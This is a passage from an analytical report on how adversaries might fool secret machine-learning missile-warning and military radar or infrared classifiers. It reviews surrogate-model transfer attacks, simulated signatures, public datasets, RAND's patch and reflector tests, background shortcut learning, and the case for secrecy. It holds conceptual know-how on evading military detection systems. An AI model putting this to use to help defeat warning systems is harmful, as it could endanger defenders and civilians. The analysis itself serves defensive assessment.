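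A test record also covers only the missiles, while a model learns to separate missiles from false tracks using examples of both. False tracks depend on the defender's sensors and software as well as on fires and sunlight, so an outsider has no list of them.

The adversary has some control over the real data, because it decides what to fly. Falcone and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately corrupt, or "poison", a model's training data. A state could do something similar by flying its missiles in a misleading way for years. This would be slow and expensive, and developers could still add simulated flights of other kinds.

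### Three rules for the same empty corner

An adversary could correctly list what is missing from the training data and still not know how the model would classify it. Suppose a state has only ever flown bright missiles that burn for a long time, and now builds one with brightness 8 and burn time 2, in the empty corner of the two-feature example. The state is right that the defender has no recording of anything similar. But Rule A, which looks only at brightness, would still catch the missile, while Rule B would miss it.

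Another possible rule, Rule C, reports a missile whenever twice the brightness plus the burn time is at least 17.5. It also gets every training example right, since the faintest, briefest missile in the data scores 18 and the brightest, longest fire scores 17. Rule C catches the new missile, which scores 18, but would miss a slightly dimmer one with brightness 7, which scores 16. Its blind spot covers half of the empty corner.

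If the state could narrow the choice to Rules A and B and thought them equally likely, its missile would have an even chance of getting through. A test flight could improve those odds. If the state reads the defender's reaction correctly 80 percent of the time and sees no sign of detection, it can be 80 percent confident that the detector uses Rule B. But the flight might also give the defender a real example to train on.

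The defender may also have used simulated missiles to rule out Rule B before the state built anything, and the state couldn't tell this from its list of past flights.

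## Could a stand-in built from known simulation methods replace the secret model?

An adversary that can't afford hundreds of test launches could do most of its searching on a surrogate model, its own imitation of the warning model. It would find inputs that fool the surrogate and hope that they also fool the original. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial example made on one model succeeds against another. Searching a surrogate uses no missiles and gives the defender nothing to record. But the defender's sensor recordings are secret, so the adversary would have to simulate most of the surrogate's training data.

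No public source describes anyone trying this against a missile warning model. The closest experiments used small photographs and radar images of military vehicles.

### Why models share mistakes

Models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes because they learn to rely on the same features. In the two-feature example, missiles and fires burn for the same length of time and differ only in brightness, so Rules A, B and C all have to use brightness. Suppose the adversary's surrogate has learned Rule A, which reports a missile whenever brightness is at least 5. The adversary dims a missile with brightness 6 and burn time 6 to brightness 4.9. Rule B also misses the dimmed missile, and so does Rule C, because twice the brightness plus the burn time is now 15.8, below the rule's threshold of 17.5.

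Transfer is less reliable the other way. If the surrogate has learned Rule C, the missile starts with a score of 18, and the adversary can lower it to 17.4 with a tiny change, to brightness 5.75 and burn time 5.9. Rules A and B still catch that missile because the change, though in roughly the right direction, is too small.

Researchers compare such directions using gradients. A model's gradient lists how fast its score changes as each feature changes. For two gradients *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

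cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gradient of Rule A is (1, 0) and that of Rule C is (2, 1), so their similarity is 2/√5, or 0.89.

Models can also share weaknesses. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling radar classifiers, cites earlier work in which biases in radar data led networks to rely on background clutter. If two networks rely on the same clutter, the same change to it could fool both.

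The data have much less influence in the empty corner, where the rules disagree, so an adversary whose surrogate learned Rule B could badly misjudge a target that learned Rule A. This is a problem for the adversary because it would be looking for blind spots in such gaps. A surrogate is a better guide to the target near the training examples, but the defender's model is also likely to be most accurate there.

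### RAND's test of what secrecy is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the target's data or design. It was published by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. The target was a small neural network that correctly labelled 73 percent of the photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

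The attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. An attacker with a perfect copy of the target could calculate these changes on the copy. In the other four cases, the attacker had to train a surrogate model, calculate the changes on that, and see whether they also worked on the target. The researchers assumed that the attacker guessed wrong about any information it lacked.

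| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Keeping everything secret saved the defender only 10 of the 65 points. Learning either secret helped the attacker more if it already knew the other. Getting the training data gained the attacker two points if it didn't know the architecture, but five if it did. Knowing only the data and knowing only the architecture gave results one point apart, which is too small a gap to show which matters more, since training the surrogates again might reverse it.

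The paper also leaves unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the architecture was. The main text describes a target with 64 hidden layers and a surrogate with 32, but a note describes the target as a simple three-layer network. The figures 64 and 32 may refer to units within a layer.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that revealing such details gave the attacker only minor advantages in this experiment. They still advised the Pentagon to protect model parameters and training data, partly because an attacker without them has to spend more on building its own.

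There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers would hold for missile warning, where they would make secrecy hardly matter. The attacker without the target's training data still trained on the same sort of small photos, and the researchers suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any two models trained on it will be much alike. They also blurred the attacker's photos heavily to imitate a different sensor, and the attacker lost only another two points. But a blurred photo still comes from a real one, whereas a simulated plume may be wrong in ways that blurring doesn't imitate.

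The attack was also digital, so the attacker could alter every pixel in the file. Nobody can do that to a distant satellite's data without first breaking into its network. The attacker did much worse in RAND's field tests with a real vehicle. The researchers warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

### Five radar classifiers with the same training images

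In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with changes that someone could in principle make to a real object. They worked with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving antenna. In simulation, they added a few metal reflectors to scenes containing military vehicles and used a program to search for an arrangement that would fool the AConvNet network from many viewing directions. The fooling rate was the share of images that the network recognised correctly without the reflectors but got wrong with them.

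With four reflectors, the rate was 69.1 percent. With reflectors in random positions, it was only 7.4 percent, so most of the effect came from the search and not from the extra bright spots. The rate rose to 76.9 percent when the AConvNet arrangements were used on another network, AlexNet. An earlier version of the paper showed the same pattern, with 65.8 percent for AConvNet and 73.5 percent for AlexNet.

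The attack probably worked better on AlexNet than on the network it was made for because AlexNet is easier to fool. Arrangements made on the other networks tended to be less effective on networks they weren't made for, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool. All five networks recognised between 98.8 and 99.7 percent of ordinary test images, so an adversary couldn't tell from accuracy how easy its target was to fool.

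This was still an easy case for transfer. All five networks learned from the same measured images, in which every picture of one type of vehicle shows the same physical scene. The attack also relied on accurate estimates of the radar's specifications. With a single reflector, the fooling rate was 99.2 percent if the attacker knew the exact direction the radar was looking from, but 47.3 percent if its estimate could be up to 45 degrees off. That drop is much larger than the one RAND's attacker saw from not knowing the model.

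### What goes into a simulated signature

An adversary without the defender's recordings has to calculate what the sensors would record. For an infrared satellite, a plume model calculates the temperature and composition of the exhaust and how much infrared light it gives off at each wavelength. An atmospheric model then calculates how much of that light the air absorbs on the way up. For a radar, a scattering model calculates how the object's surfaces reflect radio waves. In both cases, a sensor model has to add the instrument's blur and noise.

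Much of this physics is public. HITRAN, a database of how gases absorb and emit light, began as a US Air Force project and is now free to download. Civilian scientists use MODTRAN, an atmospheric code the Air Force helped develop, to remove the effects of the air from satellite images. Governments guard their detailed plume codes more closely, although the general methods are in textbooks.

The radar methods are easier to trace. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulators into two families. Full-wave simulators solve the electromagnetic equations with few approximations, but are too slow to produce large training sets. Faster simulators use approximations that work when an object is much larger than the radar's wavelength. The paper's simulator, Salsa, uses two of these approximations, one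 to follow rays as they bounce between surfaces and another to calculate what the last surface sends back. The French defence ministry funded that work. Lemeire and colleagues, working in Australia with US Air Force funding, used the same two approximations for their reflectors.

Such methods have passed between rivals before. Poteat writes that a CIA engineer who knew of Russian mathematical models for the radar cross-section of complicated shapes passed them to Lockheed's Skunk Works, which used them in its stealth designs. Poteat doesn't name the models' author, but it was probably the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, whose book on how edges scatter radio waves was published in Moscow in 1962. The models let Lockheed calculate an aircraft's echo, but the target figure had come from PALLADIUM.

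A simulation's inputs are harder to share than its equations, and each side has only some of them. The adversary knows its own missile's shape, materials and fuel, which the defender may have to guess, while the defender knows its sensor's exact wavelengths, its noise and the software that processes the data.

*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attacker could find out much of what it doesn't know about a radar. It could get the frequency and resolution from intelligence and received signals, and the viewing angle from a satellite's orbit. An infrared satellite sends out no radar signals, so the attacker would need documents or spies to learn how its sensor works.

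### How much survives the step from simulated to real?

Peng and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, ran the most direct test of a simulated stand-in. They used a US Air Force collection of 1,345 measured radar images of ten types of vehicle, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. They trained eleven target networks on the measured images and the stand-ins on the simulated ones. They calculated the attack's pixel changes from the simulated images alone, limiting each change to 16/255, and then added them to the measured images.

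The surrogates labelled over 99.9 percent of the simulated images correctly, but only 46 to 66 percent of the measured ones. An adversary that tested its surrogate only on its own simulated images would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on measured ones.

The attacks were about half as effective when the surrogate was trained on simulated images instead of measured ones. Six attack methods fooled the targets between 47 and 80 percent of the time with measured images, but only 25 to 43 percent of the time with simulated ones. Even the lowest of these rates was far above that of random noise of the same size, which caused errors less than 0.2 percent of the time on average. Peng and colleagues think the attacks still worked because a simulated tank and a real one share the same electromagnetic structure. For most pairs of images, the surrogate's gradient pointed at least slightly in the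 same direction as the targets' gradients.

They then improved the surrogates without using any measured data. Let *g* be the gradient of the original surrogate, *g*′ that of an adjusted version, and *x* a simulated image. They looked for adjustments that gave a high value of

½ [cos(*g*′(*x*), *g*′(*x* + noise)) + cos(*g*′(*x*), *g*(*x*))].

The first term is high if the gradient keeps its direction when the image changes slightly, as it might between simulation and reality. The second keeps the new surrogate close to what the old one had learned. This raised the success rate of a basic attack from 25 to 47 percent with one surrogate and from 18 to 46 percent with another. The best combination of surrogate and attack reached 58 percent.

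Across 100 variants of one surrogate, the score correlated at 0.85 with actual success against the targets. An adversary could therefore pick its more promising surrogates without testing any of them on the secret model. It still wouldn't know how likely the attack was to work, because success varied by target. The improved surrogate that averaged 47 percent fooled one target 68 percent of the time and another, MobileNetV2 again, only 29 percent.

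These figures may overstate how well simulation works. Camus and colleagues point out that the makers of the paired collection used detailed information about the actual vehicles to match the simulated images to the real ones as closely as possible. The images also cover only a 70-degree range of viewing directions. Classifiers that other researchers had trained on the simulated half reached almost 95 percent accuracy on the measured half, but the same techniques reached only 66 percent in slightly less favourable conditions.

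For their own test, Camus and colleagues downloaded ordinary 3D models of ten vehicles from the internet, without trying to match them to the particular vehicles in the real radar images. A single graphics card produced 21,600 simulated images in less than ten minutes. Classifiers trained on these correctly identified up to 86 percent of the real images, compared with about 99 percent for networks trained on real ones. A usable stand-in for this task is therefore cheap to build, though it makes more than ten times as many mistakes as a network trained on real images. A stand-in for a missile warning model would be harder to build, since nobody can download an accurate 3D model of a rival's secret sensor.

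### When both sides make the same wrong assumption

The case for a simulated stand-in would be much stronger if the defender had also trained its model on simulations. If both sides used simulators that left out the same physical effect, both models would learn from signatures without that effect and might make the same mistake when a real signature included it.

Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning. When Camus and colleagues left these bounces out of their training images, accuracy on real images was 77.9 percent. It was 79.4 percent when they included bounces off perfectly flat ground, and ranged from 82.3 to 86.4 percent with nine kinds of rough ground. Simplifying the ground lowered accuracy by several points even though the vehicle models stayed the same. Lemeire and colleagues left out a similar effect, the bounces between their reflectors and the vehicle,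 so their fooling rates might also change on a real vehicle.

An error shared by a public simulation and the secret model could be more useful to an adversary than to the defender. The adversary can fire its own rocket engine on a test stand, measure the plume, and compare the measurements with the simulation. If the simulation is wrong about that engine, a defender who relied on it is probably wrong in the same way. This is an inference from how simulation works, and it applies mainly to missiles that have never flown in view of the defender's satellites, because after a real flight the defender can also correct the simulation.

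Different assumptions would weaken the link between the two models. Camus and colleagues also tested classifiers on simulated images with a different kind of ground from the one in their training data, and accuracy fell by about 3.7 points on average. That loss is small, but they changed only the ground and kept the same simulator and vehicles. An adversary and a defender working separately would probably differ on the sensor, the missile and the weather, among other things. The test also measured accuracy, not transfer, which may suffer more from the same mismatch because adversarial changes depend on details that can be slightly wrong without stopping a classifier from recognising a tank.

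The defender can also avoid relying on any single assumption. When Camus and colleagues trained on a mix of all nine kinds of ground, accuracy on real images reached 87 percent, slightly better than with the best single kind. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used Salsa together with an older simulator that represents an object as a set of scattering centres, and reached almost 88 percent. An error in one simulator does less harm if the other gets the same feature right, but mixing simulators can't add an effect that all of them leave out.

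No published experiment seems to have given attacker and defender separate simulators and measured how well attacks transfer between their models. The closest comparison for the Space Force's track filter, which reportedly learned from real data, is the work of Peng and colleagues, who used surrogates trained on simulated data to attack models trained on measurements. Shared simulation errors would matter more for a model that had learned about a new missile entirely from intelligence estimates.

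### Combining several surrogates with a few launches

An adversary unsure which assumptions the defender made could train many surrogates, each on different ones, and keep only the changes that fool all of them. In the two-feature example, dimming the missile to 4.9 fools Rules A, B and C. Shortening its burn time to 2 while leaving the missile bright does not fool all three, because Rule A ignores burn time. By testing against several surrogates, the adversary would therefore learn that relying on the empty corner was risky. But agreement among surrogates is reliable evidence only if at least one of them resembles the real target, since surrogates built from the same wrong simulator could all make the same mistake.

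A few tests on the real model could help check the surrogates. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* that attacks relying on transfer alone succeed inconsistently. Their decision-based attack uses gradients from one or more surrogates to suggest directions, then tries these and some random directions on the target to see whether they bring the boundary closer. One version uses a few extra queries to find out how much weight to give each surrogate, so a poor surrogate does less damage. The method outperformed eleven earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and improved further with more surrogates.

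A surrogate would probably help less against a track filter than against an image classifier. Ma and colleagues build on the geometrical result that the best estimate of the target's gradient is the gradient's projection onto the directions the attacker has tested. With *d* features and *k* random directions, the squared cosine similarity between that estimate and the true gradient averages *k*/*d*. A surrogate whose gradient has cosine similarity α with the true gradient achieves α² without any tests. It therefore replaces about α²*d* tested directions, so it saves fewer tests when there are fewer features.

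Suppose α is 0.5. For an ImageNet photo with 150,528 pixel values, the surrogate would replace about 37,600 tested directions. For a filter with 40 features, it would replace only ten. That could still save many launches, because measuring the effect of one direction usually takes several queries. But if the surrogate's similarity were only 0.1, it would replace less than one random direction for the filter, and the adversary would be better off without it. Nobody outside the defender's organisation can measure that similarity without testing the real system.

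## Do public datasets, contests and solicitations give the design away?

An adversary can use a good deal of public material to start building a surrogate. Armed forces release datasets so that outside researchers will improve recognition software, and they describe the systems they want when they invite companies to bid. Most of the datasets contain radar images of ground vehicles, so they are only indirectly relevant to missile warning.

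### From Soviet tanks to Chinese cars

The standard dataset for military radar recognition is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, released in the 1990s. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross write in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* that an airborne radar recorded the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at an air base in Florida in November 1996. The radar could make out details about 30 centimetres across. Its targets were nine Soviet-designed vehicles, including the T-72 tank, and an American bulldozer. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images, while later papers give 14,557. The difference equals the number of images of a reference object that isn't a vehicle, 2,539.

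In the usual test, a network learns from images taken at 17 degrees above the horizon and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1 percent accuracy on this test. *SRAW-Attack* reports up to 99.65 percent, but on a random split of the images. Shaya warns that random splits make the test easier by putting near-identical pictures of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

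The paired images that Peng and colleagues used to test simulated surrogates came from SAMPLE, a newer Air Force dataset based on MSTAR. Five of its ten vehicles are American, including the M1 tank. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the Air Force cleared part of the data for public release, and only US government agencies and their contractors can get the rest. The dataset's makers also published the simulation's main simplifications, such as flat, empty ground and vehicles without dents or dirt.

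Most of the newer datasets are Chinese. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 open radar datasets, and all 18 from 2020 or later come from China. Zhou and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so they may know Chinese datasets best. The same university produced ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts every image twice. The dataset's actual total of about 97,000 images is still more than six times that of MSTAR.

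Some institutions are much more cautious. Cranfield University in Britain keeps a radar dataset of military vehicle models under permanent embargo "due to the nature of data", according to the catalogue entry by Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2019), *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*.

### Contests

The Air Force Research Laboratory also sets public challenges. In one, AdaptSAPS, a program receives radar images one at a time, decides whether each shows a target, and is then given the right answer to learn from. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes another, for which the laboratory released radar data on 33 civilian vehicles and 22 reflectors. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran the xView contest with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Entrants had to find 60 kinds of object, such as trucks and buildings, in satellite photographs.

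None of the 21 entries in the laboratory's public list, SDMS's *Available Data*, mentions missile warning in its name. That list covers only one laboratory, so a missile warning contest could exist elsewhere. A 2026 military contest, DIU's *Rising Smoke Prize Challenge*, did involve missiles, but from the attacker's side. It offered $250,000 for the design of a radar seeker that would guide a small missile to its target.

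### The September 2026 solicitation

Governments may reveal more when they buy a system than when they run a contest, because they have to tell companies what they need. The example closest to a warning model is DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for software that fuses data on space and missile threats.

| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Tell closely spaced objects apart, attribute events to particular actors or platforms, update models of weapon performance, send alerts with confidence scores | The threshold for an alert |
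| Data | Live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data, classified intelligence reports | Which sensors, and their resolution or wavelengths |
| Delay | At most 5 seconds from the arrival of data to display, ideally 2 | How long the data take to arrive |
| Volume | About 20–30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes a minute | How many sensors or objects this covers |
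| Weaknesses | Existing tools struggle to separate closely spaced objects, track emerging threats and keep threat models current | How often they fail, and on what |
| Models | Vendors must document their algorithms and training data, and gain an advantage if they can use synthetic data | The architecture, the data and the required accuracy |

Thirty megabytes a minute is 4 megabits a second, less than many single high-definition video streams. Unless the figure applies to each feed separately, the system would normally receive processed tracks, reports and short clips, not the full output of many sensors. An adversary could infer from this roughly where the software would sit in the processing chain, but not what it would miss.

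The weaknesses that DIU disclosed look more useful to an adversary. In February 2026 DIU had also asked for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The two requests suggest that the Pentagon still finds it hard to tell objects apart, but physicists have argued publicly about decoys since the 1960s. DIU's admission that threat models are hard to keep current is probably more valuable, because it implies a delay between when a new foreign weapon appears and when American models include it. A state planning to use a new missile would like to know how long that delay is, but DIU gave no figure.

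DIU shares further details only with the companies it shortlists. The winner also needs a security clearance for its premises and staff with top-secret clearance. The solicitation asks for open standards, not the open-source system Peck reported, which would have exposed far more. Open standards are public rules for how programs exchange data, and the programs themselves can stay secret.

### Which details would help an adversary?

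Labels are the names of the things a model can recognise. A full list of a warning model's labels would be a serious leak, because a state could learn from it which of its missiles the defender had examples of. Public lists are a poor guide to secret ones. For example, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has described a radar system that identifies 34 military ground vehicles, but says this is a demonstration list, chosen to keep the description unclassified.

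An adversary needs to know the resolution of the defender's sensor to simulate what it would record. MSTAR's 30-centimetre resolution is that of one aircraft radar from the 1990s, and it doesn't reveal the blur or noise in an infrared satellite's images.

A performance measure can reveal which mistakes developers care about. AdaptSAPS ranks programs by

score = (*E* + 1 − *D*) / 2,

where a lower score is better. *E* is the average gap between the confidence that a program reports and the share of images that really show targets. *D* is the chance that the program gives a random target a higher confidence than a random non-target. A program with an *E* of 0.1 and a *D* of 0.9 scores 0.1. *D* treats missed targets and false alarms alike, so a developer who tuned a program to this score would have no special reason to avoid misses. If the same were true of a warning model, an adversary would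 want to know. But targets make up 30 to 60 percent of the images in the standard AdaptSAPS exercises, while Space Force operators see far more false alarms than real events. A measure that suits the exercise would be a strange choice for the operators.

Architectures are probably the least valuable of these secrets, since RAND's attacker did only slightly better when given the target's architecture. The source of the training data could matter more. Sandia names the program that generates its synthetic images and says its system needs no real images for training. An adversary with access to that program could look for errors in it that Sandia's system might share.

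A list of the model's known errors would help an adversary most, because it could make the search unnecessary. Nobody has published such a list for a warning model, though researchers have published one for MSTAR.

### Recognising a tank by the grass around it

Shaya traces the discovery to Schumacher and colleagues, who reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles. Shaya repeated the check with a modern network, blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image. This removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

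All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of vegetation change its radar echo (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*). If each vehicle stood on slightly different grass, and the test images came from the same spots, the grass would identify the vehicle. The collection details that could confirm this are not public.

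Shaya's result shows that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network that sees the whole image might still ignore it. Li and colleagues measured how much such networks actually use it. They divided each image into background *B*, vehicle *V* and shadow *S*, hid some regions behind random noise, and recorded the network's score *v* for the correct answer. The contribution of the background, known as its Shapley value, is

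φ(*B*) = ⅓[*v*(*B*) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(*BV*) − *v*(*V*)] + ⅙[*v*(*BS*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*BVS*) − *v*(*VS*)],

where the letters in brackets are the regions left visible and ∅ means none. Each difference is the gain from revealing the background, and the weights average that gain over the six orders in which someone could reveal the three regions.

Across eight networks, the background supplied 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. The network that relied on the background most was also the most accurate on the test images, at 98.2 percent, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. The exact shares depend on what researchers substitute for a hidden region, but other methods also suggest heavy reliance on the background. Shaya cites an experiment in which removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy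 from 98 to 33 percent.

ATRNet-STAR has the same problem, although its makers had criticised MSTAR for it. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, then tested them on new images from those scenes and from three cluttered scenes (a factory, a city and woodland). Random guessing among the 40 vehicles would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
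|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the background caused some of the networks' errors, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight points. But the change of scene had lowered accuracy by 74 points, so most of the loss must have other causes. One may be the ground still included in the square around each vehicle.

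### Would an operational model have the same flaw?

A missile warning model can't learn to recognise the grass in MSTAR's images, because it is trained on data from different sensors looking at different things. Even among radar models, what a model learned from the background in one place was nearly useless in another. An adversary that studied the errors of models trained on MSTAR would therefore learn little about a particular secret model.

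The same underlying cause could affect secret warning models, since networks use whatever separates the classes in their training data. Real launches in a warning model's training data come largely from test ranges and space centres, so the model might learn to rely partly on a launch's surroundings. No public evidence shows that any warning model does this. Developers could check for it as Shaya did, by hiding one kind of information at a time.

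Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to the problem of a new missile. Networks trained to recognize 40 vehicles in images taken from 15 degrees above the horizon correctly identified 22.4 percent of images taken from 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half of the training images for 30 of the vehicles with images from 60 degrees. Accuracy on the other ten vehicles, which still had no training images from that angle, fell to 9 percent. The networks mistook 89.5 percent of the images of those ten for one of the 30.

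Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat the look of a steep angle as a sign of a familiar vehicle. Filling most of a gap in the training data had made the networks worse at handling the part still missing. Something similar could happen when a new warning satellite comes into service and developers add its recordings of familiar missiles to the training data. The model might then be even more likely to mistake a missile the satellite has never seen for a known one. That confusion does no harm if the model only has to raise an alarm. The danger would be that it mistakes the missile for something familiar that operators ignore, such as a space launch or a fire.

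### Should the design be secret?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish a cipher and invite others to break it so they can find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

The history of MSTAR supports openness to some extent. Without needing permission or a clearance, researchers at a Chinese military university measured the background problem in an American dataset, and a researcher in Arizona found it in the Chinese replacement. Public data also produce better models, and Liu and colleagues say that a lack of public data has held back radar recognition. Remote sensing has about as many papers as computer vision, but Zhou and colleagues found only about a quarter as many public code repositories. They want more open work, in what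 they call "safe open-source ecosystems".

But two decades after Schumacher's warning about the flaw, more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR, by Liu and colleagues' count.

The case for secrecy is that a learned model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. An army that suspects the enemy has its key can pick a new one at random, making the enemy's knowledge of the old one useless. Retraining a model doesn't offer the same protection, because the new model can have the same flaw. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points, and the flaw came back every time. It also appeared across architectures. With the vehicle hidden, a small network still scored 61.8 percent on MSTAR, and one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 79.2 percent. The flaw was in the data, and new data are slow to collect. The ATRNet-STAR dataset took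 nearly two years to make and has the same problem.

A detection threshold is easier to change, but it is a poor choice for the secret setting that protects the system, because lowering it enough to catch an unfamiliar missile could give operators too many false alarms.

Each side is right about different information. Publishing the fact that networks learn from backgrounds helps every developer check for it, and gives an adversary little to use against a particular model. Publishing the errors of a model in service would give an adversary something to use against that model and be of little help to other developers, at least until its owner had corrected them. The owner of a secret model still needs somebody to look for those errors. DIU's solicitation provides for government evaluators to examine the algorithms and data, though they will be far fewer than the researchers who have worked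 on MSTAR.

Some outside testing is possible without releasing everything. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, proposed a standard test based on MSTAR whose correct answers would stay secret, so that nobody could tune a program to them. This would allow a fairer comparison of the methods that outsiders submit, but it wouldn't let them examine a secret government model. The government would have to admit outsiders to the program or release the model for that.

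A public release is hard to reverse. By January 2004, five months after the Air Force Research Laboratory released AdaptSAPS, people had downloaded it 336 times. Of those downloads, 41 came from the laboratory's own website, some of them by people abroad. The other 295 came from a commercial file-sharing site, and the laboratory had no information about who made them.

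## Would a weakness found in a model survive real conditions?

A change that fools a model on a computer must also work on a real object, at a real distance, and in front of a sensor the adversary doesn't control. RAND's study was unusual because it tested this outdoors. In its experiment with small photographs, attackers did well even without the model's data or design, but a similar attack on a real vehicle mostly failed. Other researchers have since fooled infrared detectors with objects they built, though the targets were mainly people, who are far cooler than a rocket.

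### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They then used three models, each trained on a different set of overhead images, to look for the Jeep in the footage. The attack used adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed by computer to disrupt a model's detections. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of each model, limited the patches to printable colours, and designed one patch to work at a range of sizes.

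When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches, fixed to the Jeep or laid along its route, had much less effect. From about 100 feet up, they could still confuse a model, which in one case reported the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

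The researchers estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves. They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that hid a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow the vehicle. They assumed that errors in different frames are independent, which favours the defender. But a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, since the view has hardly changed.

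### Reflectors and static

RAND's radar experiment took place entirely on a computer. The researchers pasted images of vehicles from the MSTAR dataset into larger radar scenes and trained a model to find and name them. Then they added the simulated echo of a one-foot-wide metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects with naming them correctly, fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors in random places had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model to cope with a reflector on the vehicle, the score recovered to 56 percent.

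Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which is a drawback in a hiding place. A defender who noticed one might send a camera to inspect it.

The recovery to 56 percent shows how quickly a defender can fix a known weakness, but these defenders knew exactly which attack to train against. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack can be used only once if the defender discovers it, and admit that attacks meant to hide something are hard to discover. Being fooled once is a setback in a long war, but in a nuclear attack the defender may get no chance to retrain.

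In a third experiment, crude attacks did more damage than a sophisticated one that took more effort. A model that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82 percent of the time on average. Adversarial changes to the recordings, too faint to hear, cut that to 70 percent. Plain static cut it to 56 percent, and a lower sampling rate cut it to 32 percent. The comparison was a little unfair to the adversarial method, which its inventors had designed to fool transcription software.

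This is largely why RAND judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the targeted model and often a means, which no real attacker would have, of altering its input, while cheaper methods may work better. Research on radar recognition supports this judgment. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes how ordinary jamming already makes it hard for learned models to pick out a target's echo, and notes that most such models assume clean or only mildly corrupted signals.

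RAND's verdict has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. They studied only hiding, and left decoys and other ways of causing false alarms for later work. They did not consider hackers who change the data inside a network. They tried only a few combinations of model and attack, and expected attacks to improve. A newer method had already fooled speaker-recognition models over the air in 70 to 100 percent of laboratory trials. But the researchers failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

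### What researchers have built since

Infrared attacks have progressed furthest from digital to physical tests. Early ones used light bulbs and heated clothing, according to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists later versions that need no power, such as warming and cooling pastes, and clothes with patches of insulation that fooled pedestrian detectors from several angles. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports hiding people from detectors in both digital and physical tests. Infrared detection of vehicles is vulnerable too, judging by earlier work cited in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026).

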